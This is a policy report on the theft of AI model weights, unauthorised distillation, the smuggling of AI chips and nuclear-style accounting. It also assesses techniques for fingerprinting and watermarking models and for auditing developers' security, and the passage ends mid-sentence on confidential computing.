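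Distillation is much easier to detect than a theft of weights, because every question passes through the developer's own systems. In Becker's terms, the chances of detection and attribution may be fairly high, but the penalty is often just the loss of some accounts. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The higher count could reflect better detection as well as more distillation, but the practice did continue after the public accusations in February.

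OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it too had suspended access for users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation, and had reported them to the American government. Some Chinese companies had been buying access legally. According to Večernji list, OpenAI and Google confirmed that Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had used their services, although the Pentagon lists the parent companies as having links to the Chinese army. OpenAI said that nationality alone should not decide who gets access, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from its most advanced models. A strict ban keeps out honest customers and gives the remaining Chinese users a reason to hide behind resellers, where they are harder to identify.

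In November OpenAI said that it had been closing thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of linked accounts a week, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). A single reseller of the size Anthropic described could have held all the accounts closed in a week.

OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning and shows customers only a summary. To test whether this hinders distillation, it trained some copies of a student model on the full reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but a model plausibly learns less from a summary than from the full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less useful to the distiller, even if nobody detects it.

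### How the accused companies reply

Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, but it did not quite deny ever training on Claude's answers. Alibaba did not respond to Anthropic's accusation when it became public, and Zhipu did not immediately answer Reuters' questions in November about its delayed model.

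Some critics think American developers are in a poor position to complain about distillation. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* points out that authors and others have sued OpenAI for training on their work without permission, and that OpenAI itself has called it impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. The comparison raises a reasonable point about fairness, but it doesn't settle whether a distiller broke a contract, since customers agree to terms that forbid training rival models on the answers they receive.

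Distillation is also a normal way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as DeepSeek has openly done with R1. The dispute is about distilling another developer's model without permission, so signs of distillation alone do not prove wrongdoing.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. If so, American limits on chip exports may be working better than they appear. Anthropic has long supported those limits, which is a reason to treat its argument with some caution.

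DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, if the answers were good, would be a substantial addition to the data for post-training, which refines how a model reasons and follows instructions. Post-training needs far fewer examples than pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and uses most of the trillions of tokens that large models are trained on. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.

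In the same paper, DeepSeek reports that a model with 32 billion weights, trained on those 800,000 examples, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. R1, which is much larger, solved 79.8%, so a distilled model can come fairly close to its teacher in mathematics. However, the smaller model already had considerable ability before distillation, so the result doesn't show that a developer can skip the expensive pretraining.

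Recent delays suggest that American countermeasures are having some effect. The Business Times reports that a person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for delaying the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The source was anonymous, and a model with about three trillion parameters could be late for many reasons. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model based on an existing one.

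Computing power probably matters more than distillation for the largest models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects measures against distillation to slow smaller updates first, because these depend on post-training. He told VOA that limits on renting chips abroad would do more damage to the long pretraining runs behind flagship models (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. No source has given a comparable estimate of the effect of losing distillation.

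### Washington's response

In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and American technology shares fell, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create K3, and threatened sanctions (Semafor, *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*).

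The timing casts some doubt on the accusation about Fable. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days before its shutdown in June, and it did not return until the end of that month. Moonshot could hardly have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model around Fable's answers in that time. But it could have used them in the last stages of training, and MiniMax's switch within a day shows that a distiller can move to a new model quickly.

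TechNews's *控中國竊取 AI 模型，貝森特：美擬調查且可能制裁* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 22 July that the administration would investigate whether Chinese models were distilled from American ones, and that the government did not support the theft of intellectual property. No sanctions on a Chinese developer for distillation are publicly known to have followed. The October sanctions in the Ding case concerned ordinary trade secrets.

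Existing laws are hard to use against distillation. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) notes that American prosecutors struggle to reach people abroad who break computer misuse law. To win a trade secrets case, a developer would have to link particular answers to a rival model's abilities and explain how answers it sold to customers were secret, though the hidden reasoning might be.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract answers from American models. Officials would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or imposing sanctions under emergency economic powers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Huxiu reported in July that the House had passed the bill. Hansen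 (2026) was still urging its adoption in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, so it had apparently not become law by then.

A second, milder bill from October would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. The agency would have to publish the standards within a year of finishing them, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for finishing them.

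A definition of distillation would be useful because a penalty needs a clear offence. But ordinary customers, like distillers, ask models to explain their reasoning or grade answers, and researchers may send thousands of similar prompts to test a model. A broad rule could catch these users, while distillers would know how to stay just outside a narrow one.

The strongest measure so far is a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November, has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Chinese developers lose access whether or not they have copied an American model's answers, so the rule may slow them but gives them no reason to stop distilling. It may even encourage distillation, because a developer with less computing power has more to gain from another model's answers.

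### Cases that never become public

The three leaks of weights became known because whoever had the files put them online. An intelligence service or a rival developer would keep them to itself. The public record therefore over-represents people who wanted to share a model and contains very little about those who wanted to use one in secret, who are the thieves developers and governments fear most.

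The absence of a confirmed frontier theft may be only weak evidence that none has happened. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that holders detect 5% of thefts, as in the earlier example, and make half of those public. Each theft then has a 2.5% chance of becoming known. If ten thefts had happened, the chance that none would be public is 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. Someone who began by thinking that no thefts and ten thefts were equally likely should therefore still put the chance of ten at about 44%.

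Victims sometimes do stay silent. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. Executives told employees that April, but not the public or the FBI. No customer data had been stolen, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the break-in in July 2024, and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI kept its models. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but for more than a year nobody outside the company could question their judgement.

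Developers have been much more open about distillation than about thefts of weights. A company that reports a theft admits that its security failed, which could frighten customers and investors and invite a lawsuit. By reporting distillation, it implies that its model is good enough for rivals to copy, and it can ask the government for help against them. Developers also count distillation in individual exchanges, which produces figures in the millions, while a theft of weights is a single event that may leave no trace. Distillation would therefore probably make up most of the public record even if thefts of weights were doing more harm.

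## Comparison with controlled physical goods

When somebody steals plutonium, less is left, and inspectors can detect the loss by measuring what remains. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on such measurements. AI chips can go missing in the same way. Thieves and smugglers get past the controls on both, but they usually leave more evidence than someone who copies a file.

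### How inspectors account for plutonium

The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards defines a quantity called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If a thief has taken 8 kg, the inspectors find only 102 kg, and the equation gives 100 + 40 − 30 − 102 = 8 kg. The agency calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive.

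If the store holds only sealed, countable items, the difference between the recorded amount and the amount found should be exactly zero when nothing is wrong. At a plant that dissolves spent fuel and moves the plutonium around as liquid and powder, the difference is almost never zero, because measurements are imperfect. The IAEA expects an error (one standard deviation) of about 1% at such plants, which is 8 kg at a plant that handles 800 kg a year. If inspectors set the alarm threshold so that measurement error alone would trigger it one year in 20, the threshold is a shortfall of about 13 kg, and a theft of 8 kg would trigger the alarm only about a quarter of the time.

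The glossary lists hiding a theft in the measurement error as a known concealment method. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, and sometimes arrive at short notice. In 2014 the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute put the unaccounted-for material in the American weapons programme at nearly six tons. Much of that is probably measurement error and residue in old equipment, but a theft could be hidden in it.

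The agency also plans its inspections around how long a thief would need to turn the material into bomb parts. It allows seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel. Stolen weights need no such conversion, so a thief with suitable chips could run the model the same day.

### The same equation for a file

Now suppose a developer has 12 registered copies of a model's weights on its servers and makes no authorised transfers during the year. An intruder copies the file, but the developer still finds 12 copies when it counts again, so the equation gives 12 + 0 − 0 − 12 = 0. The result would still be zero if the intruder made a thousand more copies elsewhere.

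Counting copies is still worth doing, although it can't reveal anything about copies held by other people. It would reveal a stolen disk, and a count of 13 would mean that someone had made an unregistered copy on the developer's own servers.

A developer could instead account for its outgoing data, since a terabyte of weights sent over a network has to leave through some connection. This has the same weakness as the plutonium plant's accounts. If the servers send out 100 terabytes a month and the developer can explain all but 1%, the unexplained terabyte is as large as the model. A cap on outgoing data helps because it reduces the total.

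The IAEA's second task is to establish that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. It will draw that conclusion only about countries that have accepted wider inspections. The task is feasible partly because making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it, and both are hard to hide. An undeclared copy of a model is easy to hide because it fits on a disk, but the machines needed to run it are larger and easier to find. This is one reason so many proposals for governing AI concentrate on chips.

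### How many chips have escaped control

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. It uses H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one.

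| Estimate | Period | Middle of the estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The last figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers diverted, according to indictments and press investigations, then discounts for false or failed allegations and scales up for undetected smuggling. This gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000. Reporters can find these sellers because Chinese law does not forbid the trade.

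The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. The second route and ChinaTalk's estimate both draw on earlier work by CNAS, so they are not really independent. The first route depends on a guess that authorities and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diverted computing power. Epoch AI based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

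Even so, an estimate with a fivefold range is much better than none. The researchers could work from invoices, sellers' claims and photographs. Nobody could make a comparable estimate for stolen weights, because there are no confirmed thefts of frontier models to extrapolate from and no known market to survey.

The Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of 50,000 is material unaccounted for, which raised suspicion and gives investigators a lead. It does not prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them did.

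### Prosecutions and what gave the smugglers away

The largest known cases differ enormously in size. Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations.

| Case | Quantity | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Houston: Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, exported or nearly exported | Both pleaded guilty in 2025; Hsu faced up to ten years in prison |
| Tampa: four people, with a company called Janford Realtor as buyer | 400 older A100 chips | Charged in November 2025 |
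| New York: three people linked to the server maker Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Charged in March 2026; one has pleaded guilty |
| Los Angeles: Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026; faces more than 20 years |
| Keelung, Taiwan: nine people | 130 servers, of which 74 entered China | Indicted in August 2026 |

Hsu's scheme left physical evidence at nearly every stage. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that he flew to North Carolina to inspect the chips and filed papers describing them as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. In a related case that May, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels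 with labels for an invented company, Sandkyan, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

Prosecutors think about $50 million of Hsu's chips reached China. They said they kept roughly $100 million more from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Enforcement came months late but still prevented most of the loss. It would not have done so if the first shipment had contained a model's weights, because the buyer would have needed no second shipment.

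The Super Micro case shows how smugglers can defeat an inspection. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers and sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in 2025 (The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). Inspectors saw thousands of non-working dummy servers instead. The night before a Commerce Department visit in December 2025, a camera recorded the broker Willy Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

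A state could deceive nuclear inspectors with dummy items, and the IAEA's glossary gives dummy fuel assemblies as an example. To guard against this, IAEA inspectors measure the radiation or composition of some items as well as counting them. Server inspectors could do a similar check by switching on a few of the servers.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four charges and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, who denies the charges, is due in court in May 2027, and the third man, Steven Chang, is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. This is the largest scheme, and it is not yet clear how severely courts will punish it. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, with some guilty pleas and judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

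The fines available may be too small to deter smugglers on their own. Hao Global could be fined up to twice its gross gain, according to the Justice Department. By Becker's formula, a fine of this size deters smuggling only if the chance of paying it is above 50%. Epoch AI's middle guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected. Hao Global was also a shell company with virtually no assets, so prison for its owner was the more serious threat.

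Smugglers also adjust their routes to the rules. Lui allegedly sent his servers through Malaysia and Singapore when exports to those countries did not need a licence (The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for exports to both countries and three others, except where the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Ten days later, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported on an investigation that found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The exception might cover companies like these, depending on how the department defines a headquarters.

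### Checking where a chip is

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls on chips depend on knowing where a chip went after its sale, but provide no way to find out. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify distributors, require approved shipping companies and replace paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to forge. These measures would have made it harder for Hsu to give false descriptions, but they would do less to stop a buyer who receives the chips honestly and moves them later.

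The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chips to report their location. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* predicts that manufacturers will resist because of the cost and complexity. In the best-known technique, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its circuits and sends it back. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds has covered at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly could be in Singapore but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. Network delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

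The method depends on the key staying in one chip. A file of weights cannot keep a key secret from someone who copies it, because the key is copied along with the file. A developer could still check the location of the chips that are supposed to hold its weights, but the check would pass even if a copy were running somewhere else.

### The Khan network's parts and files

Investigators in the best-known case of nuclear smuggling had to deal with both objects and files. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained designs for centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s. He built up Pakistan's own programme and then, with a network of suppliers, sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

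In October 2003 Western governments had the ship *BBC China* diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They missed at least one other container, which arrived the following March. By then Libya had given up its weapons programme and was handing over its equipment, much of which the United States flew to Tennessee. The parts were heavy and numerous, and seizing them deprived Libya of their use.

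Swiss investigators later found electronic files of nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files in 2007, partly to keep them from spreading. About a year later, officials discovered more copies in the federal prosecutor's archive. Any copies that other members of the network might have kept would have been even harder to trace, and international inspectors could not establish who else had the designs.

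Anyone who bought the designs would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb. Safeguards focus on those materials because inspectors can weigh them. A similar approach might work for AI, with safeguards on chips instead.

| | Model weights | AI chips | Plutonium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of duplication | Almost nothing: a disk and some time | Around $30,000 to buy another H100; only a few companies can make them | A reactor and a plant to extract it |
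| Trace left by theft | Perhaps a record of the transfer | Missing units, shipping papers, serial numbers | A shortfall in the stock, if it exceeds measurement error |
| Possibility of recovery | Nobody can confirm that every copy is gone | Good, if officials find the chips | Good, if officials find the material |
| Number of holders | For frontier models, perhaps a dozen developers and the companies that host their models | Thousands of companies and institutions | A small number of states and licensed operators |
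| Means of inspection | Examining the holder's locks, access lists and logs | Counting, reading serial numbers, switching on; location checks if chips support them | Weighing, sampling, seals and cameras |

Weights compare well with chips only in the row on number of holders, because few developers hold frontier weights. An inspectorate could visit every frontier developer several times a year, but it could not visit every chip owner that often. However, a single successful theft adds a holder the inspectors do not know about.

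### Whether control of chips can replace control of copies

The argument for controlling chips instead of model weights rests on properties that copied files lack. Ansari describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large data centres use a lot of electricity, governments can block chip sales, and inspectors can count chips. Even if nobody can recall a stolen file, a government might limit what the thief can do with it by restricting access to chips.

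How much chip controls achieve depends on how many AI agents the thief wants to run. Suppose that 16 H100 chips, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, produce 2,000 tokens a second and that an agent running continuously needs 50 (both figures are invented, and real ones vary a great deal). Those chips can run 40 agents. Running 100,000 agents would take 40,000 chips, which cost $1.25 billion. Controls could plausibly stop a criminal gang from acquiring 40,000 chips unnoticed, but they could not stop it from acquiring 16, and 40 agents might be enough to attack a hospital or a bank.

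The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could support about 1.65 million agents if they all ran a single stolen model at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million chips. A group of 16 is very hard to find among that many. If a state already has several hundred thousand chips, legal or smuggled, the controls limit how widely it can use a stolen model but come too late to prevent its use.

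Smaller and more efficient models weaken the argument further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. People now run compressed versions of open-weight models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use. Gomes also argues that strict limits on access push users towards smugglers and foreign providers, which reduces what governments can see.

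This objection is stronger against chip controls in general than against using them to contain a stolen file. Most of the fall in cost came from newer models that did the same work with less computing, and from cheaper hardware. The stolen file does not shrink over time. A thief can store each weight in four bits instead of eight, which cuts the minimum for a trillion-weight model from 13 H100s to seven, but the model still won't run on a laptop.

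The thief could also distil the stolen model into a smaller one. The developer cannot stop this by closing accounts, and the thief can generate as much training material as the available chips allow, including the full reasoning that OpenAI hides from its customers. The smaller model would probably lose some of the original's ability but might keep enough to be dangerous, and the number of chips would hardly limit its spread.

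Better hardware might help inspectors see what chips are doing as well as where they are. Ansari reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least developed. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Recognising training would also do little against a thief who only runs the stolen model. Meters built into chips could count the calculations performed but would not identify the file the chip is using.

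Such meters would also arrive slowly. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough chips have them. Ansari suggests adopting the standard nuclear inspectors use for seals, which can be breakable as long as tampering shows. That would make the engineering easier, but millions of chips already in use would still have no meter, and a thief would presumably choose those.

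## Technical tests of whether copying can be detected or ruled out

Controls on chips may limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, but they don't reveal the theft. An owner who finds a suspicious model can test whether it derives from their own. Before any theft, an inspector can check whether a developer guards its weights as promised. Researchers have become quite good at comparing models, at least when they have both sets of weights. Inspectors still depend mostly on ordinary security audits, and the more ambitious hardware that might help them is unfinished.

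### Comparing the weights of two models

Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step. If someone copies a model and trains it further, the copy keeps traces of the random weights the original started from. Researchers call the search for these traces fingerprinting. It doesn't require the owner to prepare anything.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and shuffling them together with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starting points would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. The test compares the two models as they are, then shuffles one model's units 99 times and repeats the comparison each time. If the models are unrelated, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance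 of producing the best match. Faster versions of the test can give far smaller probabilities.

The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Meta used to train the original Llama 2.

To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random initial weights and ran four tests at each of four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce. Similar training data therefore doesn't make two models look related. The tests also miss distillation, because a student model that starts from its own random weights counts as unrelated to its teacher.

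### False alarms

Some fingerprinting methods raise far too many false alarms. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 56 models of up to 14 billion weights, from seven families. Two models counted as related if their similarity score was at least 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
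| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal activity | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Internal activity | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP (their own) | How much each layer changes the internal activity | 100% | 0% |

Most of the methods were tested on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. PCS was tested on slightly fewer because it cannot handle one kind of compressed model. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff give two models the same prompts and compare the numbers inside them. These three methods can make unrelated models look similar, partly for a statistical reason. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers for each, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 on the usual measure of similarity. A standard correction reduces that to 0.001, but seven unrelated models still averaged 0.69 after the correction, probably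 because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

The threshold of 0.5 also makes some methods look worse than they are. With AttnDiff, related pairs averaged 0.988 and unrelated pairs 0.751, so a stricter threshold would have removed many of its false alarms. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) instead compared methods at the same 1% false alarm rate. At that rate, REEF found 63% of related pairs in a standard benchmark, and their own method found all of them. Both teams report perfect scores for their own methods, so independent replication would be useful.

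The best methods still work well after further training. Tang and colleagues tested TrFP on six models that developers had made by training Llama 2 further, and each scored close to 1 for similarity to Llama 2. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the weights of a small model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Noise as large as the weights cut the model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 50% to 27%, little better than guessing, but they could still identify the model easily.

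TrFP raised no false alarms in 672 pairs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.45%. At that rate, an investigator who used it to screen 100,000 published models for one stolen model would get about 450 false alarms. This matters less when the investigator already has a reason to suspect a particular model.

### Marks inserted beforehand

A developer can also prepare for theft by adding a watermark to its model that it can later look for in a suspect model. Some watermarks are secret strings of bits encoded in the weights. Others are secret questions that only the marked model answers in a predetermined way.

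*SEAL* (2025) describes a mark of the first kind, which can hold 64 or 256 bits. After further training, compression and merging with other models, an average of 0.95% of the bits came out wrong when testers had access to the weights, which is less than one bit in a 64-bit mark. If an unmarked model's bits were like coin tosses, the chance of at least 60 of the 64 matching would be about 4 in 100 trillion, though this is a calculation and not a measured rate of false alarms. For marks that use secret questions, *FPEdit* (2025) reports no false alarms on four models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Its mark became harder to find as testers blended in more of an unmarked model.

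Researchers often test watermarks against fairly little further training. In *CTCC* (2025), the largest of three training sets had 52,000 examples. If an example averages 500 tokens, that is 26 million tokens, and Llemma's further training was about 29,000 times as long. A thief with few chips might do no more training than in the *CTCC* tests, but a large developer could do much more. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) says that research on weight watermarks for language models is limited and that existing schemes are not robust enough, though it also proposes a rival scheme.

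A developer that puts a different watermark in each copy of a model may be able to tell whose copy leaked. A fingerprint can show only which model somebody copied, because identical copies have identical fingerprints. A ten-bit watermark is enough to distinguish 1,000 recipients, though more bits are needed to allow for errors. Meta could have marked copies this way when it sent LLaMA to researchers in 2023. Watermarks would help less against an employee with access to the original, unmarked file.

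### Llama3-V and Pangu

In May 2024 a small team with links to Stanford University released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users soon noticed that it resembled a MiniCPM model from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. Testers showed Llama3-V rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and checked whether it gave the right modern characters. The MiniCPM team had labelled such inscriptions itself and had not published the data, so an unrelated model should have failed. Zhang and Goldstein describe this method as useful in this case. Two of Llama3-V's three developers apologised in early June and withdrew the model.

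The test was persuasive because the MiniCPM team happened to have unusual private data, and most owners may have nothing so distinctive. The apology then removed most of the remaining doubt. Anyone could download MiniCPM, so the complaint was that the Llama3-V team had presented someone else's work as its own, not that it had stolen secret weights.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. They measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer, then compared how this variation changes from layer to layer in the two models. The average correlation was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Huawei's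 research laboratory denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model.

The method seems sound. When Zhang and Goldstein tried it on other models, it found 99.2% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that threshold, a positive result should raise someone's estimate of the chance of copying from 5% to about 84%. That would justify an investigation, but not a conviction. Zhang and Goldstein themselves list Pangu among "models of unclear origin".

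One of Yoon and colleagues' arguments is circular. According to Huawei's documentation, Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that even this much further training doesn't erase a fingerprint. This conclusion follows only if Pangu was derived from Qwen, which is the point in dispute.

Huawei could probably have settled the matter by showing an independent examiner its training records and some early checkpoints. A model trained from scratch would have checkpoints going back to its random initial weights. Requiring such disclosure in future disputes would be reasonable, since the accused developer usually holds the best evidence.

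Even a certain match would not have proved unauthorised copying, because Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allows others to modify and reuse it. A match also doesn't show which model was derived from the other. Zhang and Goldstein say their method cannot yet reconstruct a family tree, and two related models may share an older ancestor. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found that miqu, the model leaked by a Mistral customer's employee, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

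A dishonest owner might also try to fake a match. *SELF* (2025) compares fingerprinting methods against attacks that include false ownership claims. Developers could guard against such claims by depositing fingerprints with a neutral body before any dispute begins. TrFP's fingerprints take up less than 0.3 megabytes, which is less than a millionth of the size of a terabyte of weights, so the neutral body would not have to store the model itself.

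### A stolen model that nobody else can examine

All of the fingerprinting methods that Tang and colleagues compared need access to the inside of the suspect model. The owner can easily get this access if the model is on a public website. But if an intelligence service runs a stolen model in its own building, the owner has no file to compare and cannot test the model with a secret question.

Other methods need only the model's answers, so they could work on a model that a thief rents out. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini this way. The model scored 0.943 when compared with itself, while models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek scored about 0.50. The result is promising, but the test was easy because it compared the model with itself and not with an altered copy. Zhang and Goldstein also caution that models of different origin can give nearly identical answers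 to open-ended questions.

Better tests do little to detect secret use, because an owner needs access to a stolen model to test it. Suppose an owner has a 5% chance of getting that access. A test that recognises 92% of copies would then give the owner a 4.6% chance of detecting the theft, and a perfect test would raise that to only 5%. In Becker's terms, fingerprinting helps against thieves who publish or sell what they took but hardly affects those who keep it to themselves. It also identifies the model but not the thief, so someone still has to establish how the copy got out.

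### What an inspector can check today

An inspector who can't search for stolen copies can still examine how a developer guards its own copies. Much of this is ordinary auditing, such as comparing access lists with people's jobs, checking that former employees have lost their access, and asking staff to show that no one person can copy the file.

Random checks are good at finding carelessness. If 5% of a developer's 2,000 servers have the wrong security settings, an inspector who examines 59 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random checks are much worse at finding a single deliberate gap. If only one server has the wrong settings, an inspector who examines 59 has a 3% chance of finding it.

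In an independent penetration test, the developer hires specialists to try to break in. If they reach the weights, the protection has failed. If they don't, it has withstood one team for a few weeks, and a foreign intelligence service may have more time and better tools. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked standards for demanding tests of this kind second in cost-effectiveness among the field's needs. They also put protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that existing ones are inadequate. (Some of the paper's authors sell both services.)

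Logs can let an inspector check what happened in the months before an inspection. Each entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry, so that if anyone later alters an entry, the codes after it no longer match. An inspector who keeps the latest code can then check that nobody has rewritten the earlier entries. But a log contains only what the developer chose to record, and even a perfect log that starts in January cannot show whether somebody made a copy in December.

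### Hardware that protects the weights

Encryption protects stored weights well, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at that stage, in roughly these steps:

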